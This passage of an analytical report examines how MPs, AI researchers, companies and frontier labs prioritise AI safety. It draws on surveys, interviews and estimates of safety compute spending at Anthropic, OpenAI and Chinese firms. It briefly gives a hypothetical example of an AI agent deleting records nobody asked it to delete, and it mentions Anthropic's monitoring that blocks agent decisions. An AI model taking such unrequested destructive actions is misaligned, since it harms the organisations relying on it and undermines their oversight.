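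Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) comes closer. Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications, had 102 MPs polled in early 2026. They saw six arguments against increasing the use of AI and had to pick one:

| Argument | MPs choosing it |
|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | 31% |
| Unpredictable harms | 29% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17% |
| Harm to creative industries | 10% |
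| Use of electricity and other resources | 8% |
| Surveillance and bias | 5% |

The two safety arguments together drew 59 percent after rounding, more than three times the share for middle-income jobs. However, the question was, "Which of the following do you think would be most persuasive to MPs?" Respondents were predicting their colleagues' reactions, and a member who cared most about jobs could still have chosen fraud. Every option was also an argument against AI, so respondents did not have to weigh safety against economic growth. In a separate question about arguments for AI, MPs found better public services the most persuasive.

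Researchers studying the European Parliament have relied on what members say and write in their official work. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the way Parliament described AI hardly changed, even after ChatGPT's release, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chiappetta's *Navigating the AI frontier* (2023) analysed committee hearings for members' views on bias and regulation. Such studies can identify the positions members take in public but cannot estimate how many members would accept slower growth in exchange for more safety.

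No good survey seems to have asked national legislators in any country to weigh AI safety against military security or competition with other countries. This is a large gap because politicians often cite competition as a reason to oppose strict rules. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, names President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz among those who have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. Swartz's firm, Change Research, asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter regulation. Pollsters could ask legislators the same question and might well get different answers.

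### How wording changes the answer

| Form of question | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, or ask for more | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 70% want safety research prioritised more |
| Approve, or ask for more | US local officials (Hatz and colleagues) | 72% favour rules for safe, robust and fair AI |
| Choose between two views | US state legislators (Jacobson and colleagues) | 73% put risks ahead of innovation |
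| Choose between two goals | AI researchers (AAAI panel) | 77% put acceptable risk ahead of AGI |
| Pick one argument out of six | British MPs (Teneo) | 59% pick one of two safety arguments |
| Name one worry | AI researchers (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 3.4% name existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |

Choosing between two options did not lower support for safety, probably because respondents gave up so little by choosing it. Support looks much lower when safety is one of many concerns and researchers divide it into narrow categories. Teneo gave safety two of its six options, while the UCL team sorted answers into 51 categories. Teneo also asked the British public for AI's most important drawback, and 47 percent chose one of the two safety arguments. If Teneo had counted only the argument about unpredictable harms, the figure would have been 24 percent.

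These comparisons involve different people as well as different questions. Grace and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents one of two versions of a question on safety research, only one of which included work on bias and fairness among its examples. Almost the same share of respondents wanted more safety research under each version.

Probability estimates were more sensitive to wording. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Other respondents estimated the chance of this happening specifically because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so mentioning loss of control seems to have raised the estimates. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates'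 estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

Asking people to divide a fixed budget would show differences in priorities that ratings can miss. Two legislators might both call safety, growth, jobs and defence "very important", but if asked to divide $100 million among the four, one might give safety $25 million and the other $5 million. O'Donovan and colleagues asked how governments should change AI funding in several areas, and respondents were much more supportive of funding for healthcare and education than for the military. But they could favour an increase in every area without saying what they would cut.

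### The call for one third

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, according to The Decoder's report on the first version of their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Bengio and Hinton are pioneers of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. The group repeated the call in the final version, which *Science* published seven months later, in May 2024.

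The amount depends on which budget the one third applies to. The publisher's press release for the *Science* version, posted on Scimex as *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, gives the figure as one third of companies' and funders' "budgets", without mentioning research. For a company that spends $10 billion a year, including $6 billion on AI research and development, one third would be $2 billion if it applied only to that research and development and $3.3 billion if it applied to the whole budget. Under either wording, some of the money could go to work outside safety in the narrow sense, since the call also covers ethical use.

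A company might spend $6 million of a $100 million research budget on safety, a share close to the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic estimated for one week in July 2026. To meet the target with the same total budget, it would have to move about $27 million to safety and cut its other research by 29 percent. To avoid that cut, it would have to increase its safety budget almost eightfold, to $47 million, and its total research budget to $141 million.

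The proposal states a priority far more informatively than a rating does, because anyone with access to a company's accounts could check whether the company met it. But its lead authors work at universities and don't control corporate budgets, so they could ask for a large sacrifice without making it themselves. The 70 percent of AI researchers who wanted safety research prioritised more may not all support the proposal either, since some might have been satisfied with an increase of a few percentage points.

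### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as asking the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. In *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies building frontier models. By August 2, Willison reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

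Academic surveys mostly miss these people, many of whom work on the models in question. But the signatories selected themselves, and employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the letter. The extra 190 names probably reflect wider circulation more than a change of opinion. Signing a public letter can take more courage than answering an anonymous survey, though it takes less when the chief executive has signed too.

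The signatories asked a government to prepare for a slowdown that might never happen, but they did not promise to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it, and offered to work on the necessary tools with the government and other companies. The race models would predict this from companies that take the danger seriously but don't want to slow down alone. Signing is therefore compatible with real concern, even if this year's safety budget doesn't change.

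### From answers to behaviour

AI Impacts asked researchers what "society" should prioritise. A researcher can want society to do more safety research and still prefer that someone else do it. Measuring how often this happens would require data on both the attitudes and the work of the same people.

Bo and colleagues' survey on research with human participants comes closest to comparing stated priorities with practice. It found a gap between valuing such research and doing it, which respondents attributed partly to a lack of time and funding. This suggests that researchers' attitudes may be a poor guide to their work when someone else controls the resources. However, the survey covered one research method, among people who had already chosen to work on safety or ethics, so it cannot show whether a capability researcher who worries about AI is more likely to change fields.

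O'Donovan and colleagues call for more research on how researchers' values and priorities affect the AI systems that companies build. They began with the hypothesis that researchers help steer the technology, but concede that private capital and national security may matter more. Most of their respondents thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. If they are right, even a large change in researchers' attitudes might have little effect on what companies fund.

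The evidence on legislators is better because their votes are public. Jacobson and colleagues combined their survey with case studies of state AI legislation, and again found broad agreement that weakened when a bill imposed specific duties. A 2019 Idaho bill originally required proof that the software courts use to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. After objections, its supporters dropped that requirement but kept a rule giving the public access to information about the software, and the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that would make certain employers report applicants' race and ethnicity.

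These cases concern bias and transparency more than catastrophic risk, and the researchers chose only bills that became law. They also did not compare each legislator's survey answers with that person's votes. A future survey could do so if respondents agreed to give their names. The same approach would work for AI researchers, whom both AI Impacts and the UCL team recruited from lists of published authors. With permission, a survey team could compare how each respondent ranked safety with what that person published over the next few years.

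## What surveys and interviews show about companies that use AI

Far more companies use AI than develop it. Banks, retailers and manufacturers buy AI tools or adapt them for their own business, and surveys often ask the same person which risks concern the company and what it does about them. Researchers can therefore directly measure the gap between stated priorities and practice as respondents see it. Most of these surveys are about responsible AI, the business term for policies and controls on fairness, privacy, reliability and safety in AI use. They provide little information about catastrophic risk.

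### Risks named and risks managed

The responsible AI chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, draws on a survey that the AI Index team ran with the consultancy McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, about 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment, and none were in China. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it benefits if companies think their controls fall short, but few other surveys cover as many risks.

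Respondents said which of 15 risks were relevant to their organisation and which it was actively mitigating. The table gives the results for eight of the risks. The gap is the share who said a risk was relevant minus the share who said their organisation was mitigating it, in percentage points.

| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap | Gap a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 | 5 |
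| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 | 13 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 | 13 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 | 14 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 | 19 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 | Not asked |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 | 14 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 | 5 |

An autonomous action might be an AI agent deleting records that nobody asked it to delete. While 44 percent of organisations called this risk relevant, only 29 percent were mitigating it, so about a third of those that named the risk were not mitigating it, compared with one in 25 for inaccuracy. Both figures are minimums, because they assume that every organisation mitigating a risk also called it relevant. If 4 percent of organisations were mitigating autonomous actions without calling them relevant, only 25 percent would have done both, and 19 percent,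 rather than 15, would have named the risk without acting on it.

McKinsey says the gap is especially wide for intellectual property and privacy, but the published figures show wider gaps for autonomous actions and explainability. Employees and customers soon notice wrong answers, so the small gap for inaccuracy fits the theory that companies invest in safety where it benefits them.

The gap between the share of organisations that call a risk relevant and the share that mitigate it can narrow without any improvement in practice. For privacy, the gap fell from 14 points to 10 because the share calling the risk relevant fell from 60 to 54 percent, while the share mitigating it fell only from 46 to 44 percent. For inaccuracy, both shares rose, and mitigation rose faster. The fairness gap widened because the share mitigating the risk fell from 29 to 22 percent, a larger drop than in the share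 calling it relevant. With about 500 respondents, changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

### Companies that hardly use AI

Some companies may also report no mitigation because they have little to mitigate. A company that uses AI only to summarise meetings has no pressing need for controls on autonomous agents. Most of the 71 percent that were not mitigating autonomous actions did not consider the risk relevant, so not all of them should be counted as negligent. Some of those that did consider it relevant may have been thinking of systems they planned to buy.

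In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), 77 percent of respondents said their organisation was working on AI governance, meaning the policies and oversight for its AI systems. The share was close to 90 percent at organisations already using AI and 30 percent at those not using it. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) produced the report with Credo AI, using a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people. Both have an interest in companies taking AI governance seriously, since the IAPP certifies people to do this work and Credo AI sells software for it.

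Suppose 90 percent of organisations that use AI are working on governance, compared with 30 percent of those that don't. A survey in which 80 percent of organisations use AI would find 78 percent working on governance, while one in which only half use it would find 60 percent. The 18-point difference would come entirely from which organisations were surveyed.

Australian data show the same pattern in more detail. Fifth Quadrant, a market research firm, surveyed 418 people with influence over AI strategy at organisations that were using or introducing AI for its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which the Australian government sponsored. On average, the lowest-scoring organisations had put four or five of 45 responsible AI practices in place and used two types of AI technology, while the highest-scoring had 32 or 33 practices and used six types. Only 6 percent of the lowest-scoring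 group were very concerned about AI damaging their reputation, compared with 18 percent of the highest-scoring group. Many organisations with few controls therefore also had low stated concern, so their lack of controls, though perhaps unwise, was not a failure to act on a priority.

### Confidence and controls

Self-reported figures probably understate the gap. Respondents are often responsible for the controls they report on, and "actively mitigating" could mean anything from writing a policy to testing every system. If a third of the 29 percent that reported mitigating autonomous actions had only written a policy, the gap would be about 25 points instead of 15.

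Fifth Quadrant asked respondents to rate their organisation's performance and, separately, to say which specific practices it had put in place. The ratings were much more favourable:

- 58 percent were highly confident in their human control over AI, but only 23 percent had oversight measures designed for systems that learn or act autonomously.
- 51 percent were highly confident that they had clearly defined who was accountable, but only 25 percent had designated roles for responsible AI.
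- 52 percent were highly confident in their compliance records, and 49 percent kept comprehensive documentation of AI development.

The size of these gaps depends partly on which practice is compared with the rating. The gap on human control would shrink from 35 points to 21 if the rating were compared with the 37 percent of organisations that had some mechanism for people to intervene in AI decisions. The answers about appeals contradict each other more directly. At least three quarters of respondents agreed that their organisation had a timely process for challenging the use or results of its AI systems, but only 36 percent of organisations had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions.

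The index can overstate what organisations do, because it gives two points for a practice that is in place and one for a practice that is only planned. An organisation that planned to adopt all 45 practices but had adopted none would score 50 out of 100, which is above the average of 43 and enough to join the group that Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing".

Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports results from nearly 250 organisations that later used an online version of the index to assess themselves. Their average score, 44, was almost the same as in the survey, but they rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, while survey respondents had rated their capability to design and build responsible AI at 7.4. The difference in wording may explain some of this gap. The online users may also have been more candid because they had chosen to look for weaknesses,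 whereas the survey recruited its respondents from a commercial panel.

The online results also show that organisations tend to involve leaders and set up committees before they adopt controls for systems in use. Of the organisations surveyed, 53 percent had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, and 45 percent had a risk or governance committee. Only 20 percent had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences and declining performance once a system was in use, and 21 percent had a way to compensate or otherwise help members of the public harmed by it. Fifth Quadrant offers services to help companies move "from commitment to control", so this finding suits its business. Still, a committee is much easier to set up than continuous monitoring, and a third of the organisations said they planned to monitor for declining performance.

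Many companies also rely on vendors for safety. About two thirds of the organisations in the Australian survey used AI systems from outside vendors, but only 21 percent had checked vendors' performance claims when planning to use such a system. A respondent could sincerely report that the company manages a risk when it has only the vendor's assurance.

Among organisations in the McKinsey survey that had experienced an AI incident, the share rating their response "excellent" fell from 28 to 18 percent in a year. However, only 8 percent of organisations reported an incident, so the latest figure is based on roughly 40 of them.

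The results also depend on who chooses to answer. Companies with governance staff are probably easier to recruit for a survey on governance, which would make controls look more common than they are. Answers about budgets are likely biased the other way, because governance staff have a reason to say they need more money.

### Budgets and staff

Stanford HAI reports that about 80 percent of organisations with less than $1 billion in annual revenue expected to spend less than $5 million on responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Of those with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41 percent expected to spend $25 million or more.

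The larger budgets don't show that big companies give responsible AI a higher priority. At a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is about 0.08 percent of revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue could match that share by spending about $420,000. Total spending on AI would be a better basis for comparison than revenue, because it would show how much companies spend on controls for each dollar of AI spending. The lowest spending band, "under $1 million", also groups companies that have small budgets with those that have none.

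McKinsey found that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI had more mature controls and were more likely to report large financial benefits from AI. It concludes that this investment is "not a tax on innovation". But large companies can afford both stronger controls and better AI projects, so the comparison doesn't show whether the controls produced the benefits.

Most organisations have made somebody responsible for AI governance, but few have chosen a specialist. Information security teams had primary responsibility at 21 percent of organisations, and risk and compliance teams at 19 percent. Another 17 percent gave it to people in dedicated AI governance roles, up from 14 percent a year earlier. The share with no responsible function fell from 9 to 5 percent. On McKinsey's four-point maturity scale, organisations that gave the job to AI governance specialists or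 to internal audit and ethics teams averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those where nobody was clearly responsible. Putting somebody in charge may improve governance, but companies that take AI governance seriously are also more likely to do so.

The IAPP's 2024 survey provides a sharper comparison between priorities and resources:

| Measure | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI governance is a top-five strategic priority | 47% |
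| The organisation has a committee that deals with AI governance | 39% |
| The AI governance budget is sufficient | 18% |
| The AI governance budget is insufficient | 64% |
| The organisation is recruiting AI governance professionals | 8% |

Only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no additional people for AI governance in the next 12 months, yet just 8 percent were recruiting. Many companies also reassign existing employees, and more than half of respondents expected their privacy teams to become more involved in AI governance. The 47 percent may overstate the subject's importance to the whole company, because one table in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* labels these answers "strategic privacy priorities", so some respondents may have been ranking the work of their own department.

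Among organisations with an AI governance budget above $5 million, 62 percent called it sufficient, compared with 27 percent of those with $1 million to $4.9 million. Judging by the percentages, the top group had only about 13 organisations, so this is weak evidence that $5 million is enough.

The IAPP surveyed its members again between April and June 2025 and received more than 600 responses. Reporting the results in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) argue that good governance can speed up innovation. In the IAPP's *Navigate Digital Risk Index* (2025), which also draws on responses from more than 600 professionals, 54 percent chose AI's potential to cause or worsen harm as one of the most important digital risks, and 48 percent chose the lack of money and resources for governance.

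Privacy teams may have less capacity for this extra work than they used to. ISACA (2026), an association for technology auditing, security and governance professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. It also found that 43 percent considered their privacy budget too small. Yet ITPro's *AI is “forcing a fundamental shift” in data privacy and governance* reports that 93 percent of companies in a 2026 Cisco survey planned to invest more in privacy and governance to keep up with AI and with the expectations of customers and regulators. Cisco sells security products and so benefits from such plans. Both findings could be accurate, since companies can buy software while cutting staff, and plans to invest more may not be carried out. The two surveys also reached different people, and the median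 team size in ISACA's survey could have fallen partly because more small companies answered.

In the McKinsey survey, 48 percent of respondents named resource or budget constraints as a main obstacle to responsible AI, while only 14 percent named a lack of executive support. At least 34 percent therefore named constraints but not a lack of support. Executives at some of these companies may approve of responsible AI without paying for enough of it. But the respondents included people involved in investment decisions, who might not describe themselves as an obstacle.

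### Inside technology companies

In interviews, less senior employees described executive support differently. Around 2022, before most of the surveys above, Ali and colleagues interviewed mainly current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 employees, along with four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many of the ethics workers named a lack of support from leaders as their main problem.

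Executives set launch dates partly to satisfy investors, and product managers decided how employees spent their time. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. One interviewee, Sam, recalled being told, "We don't have time for this". Ethics staff had more success when they joined projects at the design stage.

The reliance on numerical targets also put the burden of proof on ethics staff. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to find evidence that the harm from its platform would cost more than limiting engagement. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company had no financial reason to limit engagement. When ethics staff offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often no accepted standard existed. Some ethics staff stopped using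 the word "fairness" and presented their proposals as ways to make a better product.

Reorganisations made it harder to build on earlier work. James had three managers in three months and could not find out what previous teams had tried. The work also carried personal risks. Dave, who had started the AI ethics programme at his previous employer, left because he expected to have no protection when he had to report problems close to a launch.

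A survey of managers might miss all this, as one interview illustrates. Siva, a director at a large technology company, had never consulted its fairness team and said that ethical problems "rarely surface" there, although academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva could honestly have reported in a survey that everything was under control. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors, 80 percent of whom had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

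Later research largely confirms the shortage of resources. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies, found that nearly all of them mentioned that responsible AI work had less organisational support than building and releasing AI systems. Senior and middle managers often directed hiring towards products, and the remaining responsible AI staff took on work beyond their formal roles, which contributed to burnout. Start-ups had even more difficulty than large technology companies. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed all worked at sizeable firms, so they may have had more support than most.

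More money and authority might not be enough. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers spent much of 2023 observing a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI processes. They sat in on eleven governance and project meetings and four working sessions between a governance employee and a data scientist. They had expected to improve templates, checklists and audits, but found that practitioners' resistance and lack of engagement were a more pressing problem. Ali and colleagues had described their interviewees' coworkers as mostly agreeable. But those interviewees tended to work closely with people who cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on teams that did not, so they may have encountered less resistance. The later study covers only one organisation, so it cannot show how common such resistance is.

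*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) offers some evidence that stated priorities matter. Its researchers interviewed and surveyed product managers working with generative AI, and tested whether conditions at a company predicted what the managers did. Leadership commitment, published principles and formal policies were each associated with every responsible AI practice studied. The odds ratios ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 for leadership commitment, and from 1.83 (protecting data privacy) to 7.06 (responsible AI training) for principles.

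These figures compare odds, not probabilities, so the effects are smaller than they sound. If 20 percent of product managers at companies without leadership commitment followed a practice, multiplying the odds by 4.42 would raise the share to about 52 percent, not 88 percent. The managers reported both the conditions at their company and their own behaviour, and those who cared most about responsible AI may have been more likely to notice that their company had principles. The interviews also suggest that, without incentives from the company, product managers could take only some of these actions on their own.

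## What frontier AI companies spend on safety

Evidence on what frontier AI companies spend on safety comes mainly from the companies themselves and from outsiders' estimates based on their finances. The clearest figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated on September 17, 2026, that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to July 20. Converting that share into dollars requires knowing the company's total spending on compute and the proportion that goes to research.

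### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic published the estimate days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. The same analysis measured how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, and how well the company oversees its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

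Anthropic called the 6 percent conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the analysis. The company did not count work that advances both safety and capability, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers. Including either could raise the figure substantially. If 10 percent of research compute went to work that advances both, and Anthropic counted half of it as safety, the figure would be 11 percent.

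Leaving out the mixed work makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety research. In their proposal for compute disclosures, Larsen and Dean similarly treat work as capability research if it has "any positive capabilities effects". Because the 6 percent excludes mixed work, it is best read as an estimate of what Anthropic spends on research done mainly for safety, not on everything it does that makes its models safer.

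Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute can't fully measure the company's effort. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception costs a salary but uses few chips. The definition that Westover and Sheffield propose for slowing AI development would also leave out this kind of work, because it treats activities that need little compute as negligible, which makes sense for a rule about capability research but not for a count of safety work.

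Low compute use could, however, result from safety being a low priority, rather than from safety research needing little compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that some safety research needs a great deal of compute, either for experiments or for monitoring models in use. Safety researchers with a small allocation may also choose projects that need little compute because they can't get the chips for larger ones.

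News reports disagree about what a second figure in the analysis, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research and development, which would give it no bearing on safety spending. IT之家 describes it as safety research's share of the compute for AI-driven work. If IT之家 is right, safety took twice as large a share of AI-driven research as of research overall, which would fit the idea that safety work relies less on huge training runs.

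A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of compute every week. If a large training run brings total research compute to 100 units, safety's share is 6 percent. When the run ends and the total drops to 60 units, the share rises to 10 percent, even though safety work hasn't increased. Larsen and Dean suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would smooth out such swings and reveal a trend within a year. They also suggest that companies describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, so that readers could judge whether the projects are labeled correctly.

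One advantage of the week as a baseline is that it came before the employees' letter of July 28 and Amodei's call in September, so later figures could show whether a change followed either statement. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if companies coordinate a slowdown. A rise in the safety share after such an agreement would support the theory that competition had been holding it down. Outside evaluators could make the comparison more credible, since Anthropic plans to give them about the same access to its systems and data as its internal risk assessment teams have.

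### Figures from other companies

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and introduced new safety monitoring that it says adds about 20 percent to compute use. This figure probably can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6 percent, because overhead usually means an addition to the work being monitored, not a share of everything a company does. If the monitored work took 30 percent of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would add 6 percent to the company's total compute use; if it took 5 percent, the monitoring would add only 1 percent. The figure also covers a safeguard in operation, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent was for safety research.

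Monitoring can use a lot of compute without producing any new knowledge about how to make models safe. IT之家 reports that in August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or roughly 20,000. Another Anthropic system reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers. Monitoring needs more compute as the use of agents grows, so a company that counted it as safety investment could report a rising total even if its safety research did not grow.

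The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI's breakdown allows a comparison with Anthropic:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4,100m | $142m | $183m |
| Other compute | $2,700m | $38m | $9m |
| Staff | $2,900m, with other costs | $48m | $72m |
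| Other costs | Included above | $86m | $48m |
| Total | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |
| Research share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |

Epoch AI's categories don't include safety, so the table gives the total (T in the safety share) but not the safety investment (S). Even so, it shows that the same safety share would provide much less money at a smaller company. If Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax had each given safety 6 percent of research compute, Anthropic would have spent $246 million on it in a year, Z.ai $11 million in six months and MiniMax about $9 million in nine months. A smaller company might need a much larger share to run the same safety experiments.

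Google, Meta and SpaceX are harder to compare because each develops AI alongside other large businesses. Even a complete figure for one company's compute would combine AI research with services such as search, social networks or satellite internet.

### What the prospectus adds

American accounting rules require companies to disclose total research and development expense, but not to divide it between safety and capability. Investors may therefore be unable to work out a company's safety budget, even from a prospectus that meets its legal requirements.

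On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic presents its legal form and governance as signs of its commitment to safety. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to have expertise in areas including AI safety. These directors might approve a larger safety budget than shareholders would, but the trust's power to elect them doesn't commit the company to spending any particular amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

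Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, also argues that the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness "to pay real costs for safety". This is a judgement about tone, and the filing is a prospectus written for investors. But investors can sue over misleading omissions, so a company that expected safety to reduce its profits substantially would have good reason to warn them. If Mowshowitz is right, the filing is mild evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect to make very large financial sacrifices for safety.

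Mowshowitz writes that the company would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This gives managers another reason to protect capability research.

### From a share to a dollar amount

The conversion is simple:

annual safety compute = 0.06 × research share × total compute spending

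Using Epoch AI's figures for 2025, this is 0.06 × 60 percent × $6.8 billion, or about $246 million, which would have been about 2.5 percent of Anthropic's total expenses. This estimate is only illustrative because it applies a share from one week in 2026 to all of 2025, and because the spending figures are uncertain. Epoch AI took Anthropic's total from projections that The Information reported in December 2025. It calculated the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, assuming that Anthropic's entire cost of revenue was compute. If some of that cost was not compute, research took more than 60 percent of compute.

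Anthropic has grown so fast that a figure for 2025 is far out of date. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. That implies adjusted operating costs of about $15 billion for the quarter, or $60 billion a year. Compute made up about 70 percent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. At that share, it would now spend about $42 billion a year on compute, or about $30 billion if the share has fallen to half.

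The research share is also uncertain. The high case below uses 73 percent, the share that Gan's calculation leaves for everything other than paying customers, which includes more than research. The low case assumes 50 percent. Both are illustrations, not estimates of what Anthropic spends.

| Case | Total compute spending | Research share | Safety compute at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 spending | $6.8bn | 60% | $0.25bn |
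| 2026, low | $30bn | 50% | $0.9bn |
| 2026, high | $42bn | 73% | $1.8bn |

The estimate depends as much on what counts as safety work as on the spending figures. Each additional percentage point of research compute that Anthropic counted as safety would add $150 million to the low estimate and about $307 million to the high one. Counting half of the hypothetical mixed work above would bring the share to 11 percent, or between $1.7 billion and $3.4 billion of safety compute.

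The formula also assumes that an hour on a chip costs the same whoever uses it. If safety researchers mostly got older, cheaper chips, 6 percent of chip-hours would account for less than 6 percent of the spending. Larsen and Dean propose converting all chip time into a common unit, so that an hour on a newer chip counts for more. Companies would also have to publish the conversion rates.

The $246 million for safety compute doesn't include salaries. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion on staff and other costs in 2025. If a tenth of that paid for safety staff, they would have cost $290 million, more than the compute. Much safety work needs few chips, so staff could easily be the larger expense. A full safety budget would also include outside testing, grants and the computers that run safeguards.

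To estimate what the whole industry spends on safety, an outsider needs the same inputs for every company, and the safety share is the hardest to obtain. If three companies each spent $40 billion a year on compute, 60 percent of it on research, and all three gave safety 6 percent of their research compute, the total would be $4.3 billion. If only one gave 6 percent and the others gave 2 percent, the total would be $2.4 billion. Applying Anthropic's share to its rivals could therefore produce a total almost twice the true one, and the error could be larger if Anthropic gives safety unusually high priority. An industry total is of little use as evidence unless it states each company's safety share or an equivalent count of projects and staff.

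### Comparison with proposed minimums

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed proposal for minimum shares of compute. It would have the American government require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The percentages are examples, and the group, which had worked on its proposals for less than a week, calls them tentative.

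They are also shares of all compute, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute. If research takes 60 percent of all compute, Anthropic's figure is only 3.6 percent of the total. The next table converts several proposals in the same way. The conversions use 60 percent as research's share of compute, except under the AI Futures Project's full minimum and Larsen and Dean's reallocation, which would both reduce that share to 30 percent.

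| | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 | 6% | 3.6% |
| AI Futures Project, starting level | 8% | 5% |
| AI Futures Project, full minimum | 83% | 25% |
| Larsen and Dean, after reallocation | 37% | 11% |
| One third of research spending, if applied to compute | 33% | 20% |

Anthropic's estimate is below the AI Futures Project's proposed starting minimum of about 5 percent. The group chose that level because it would do little harm even if companies effectively used all of it for capability research. It would raise the minimum once the rules seemed to be producing safety progress, and it recommends trial programmes of 5 to 20 percent in the meantime. Anthropic would need about 40 percent more safety compute to reach the starting minimum.

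Anthropic's figure might be higher or lower than 3.6 percent under the AI Futures plan's rules. A company would by default have to publish the results and code of everything it ran on its safety compute, so unpublished safety research might not count. Work that advances both safety and capability could count if the company published it.

The publication requirement addresses the problem of telling safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety allocation for capability research would pay for all of the compute and then have to share the results with its competitors, so it would gain little by cheating. An auditor would mainly need to check that the company had published the work.

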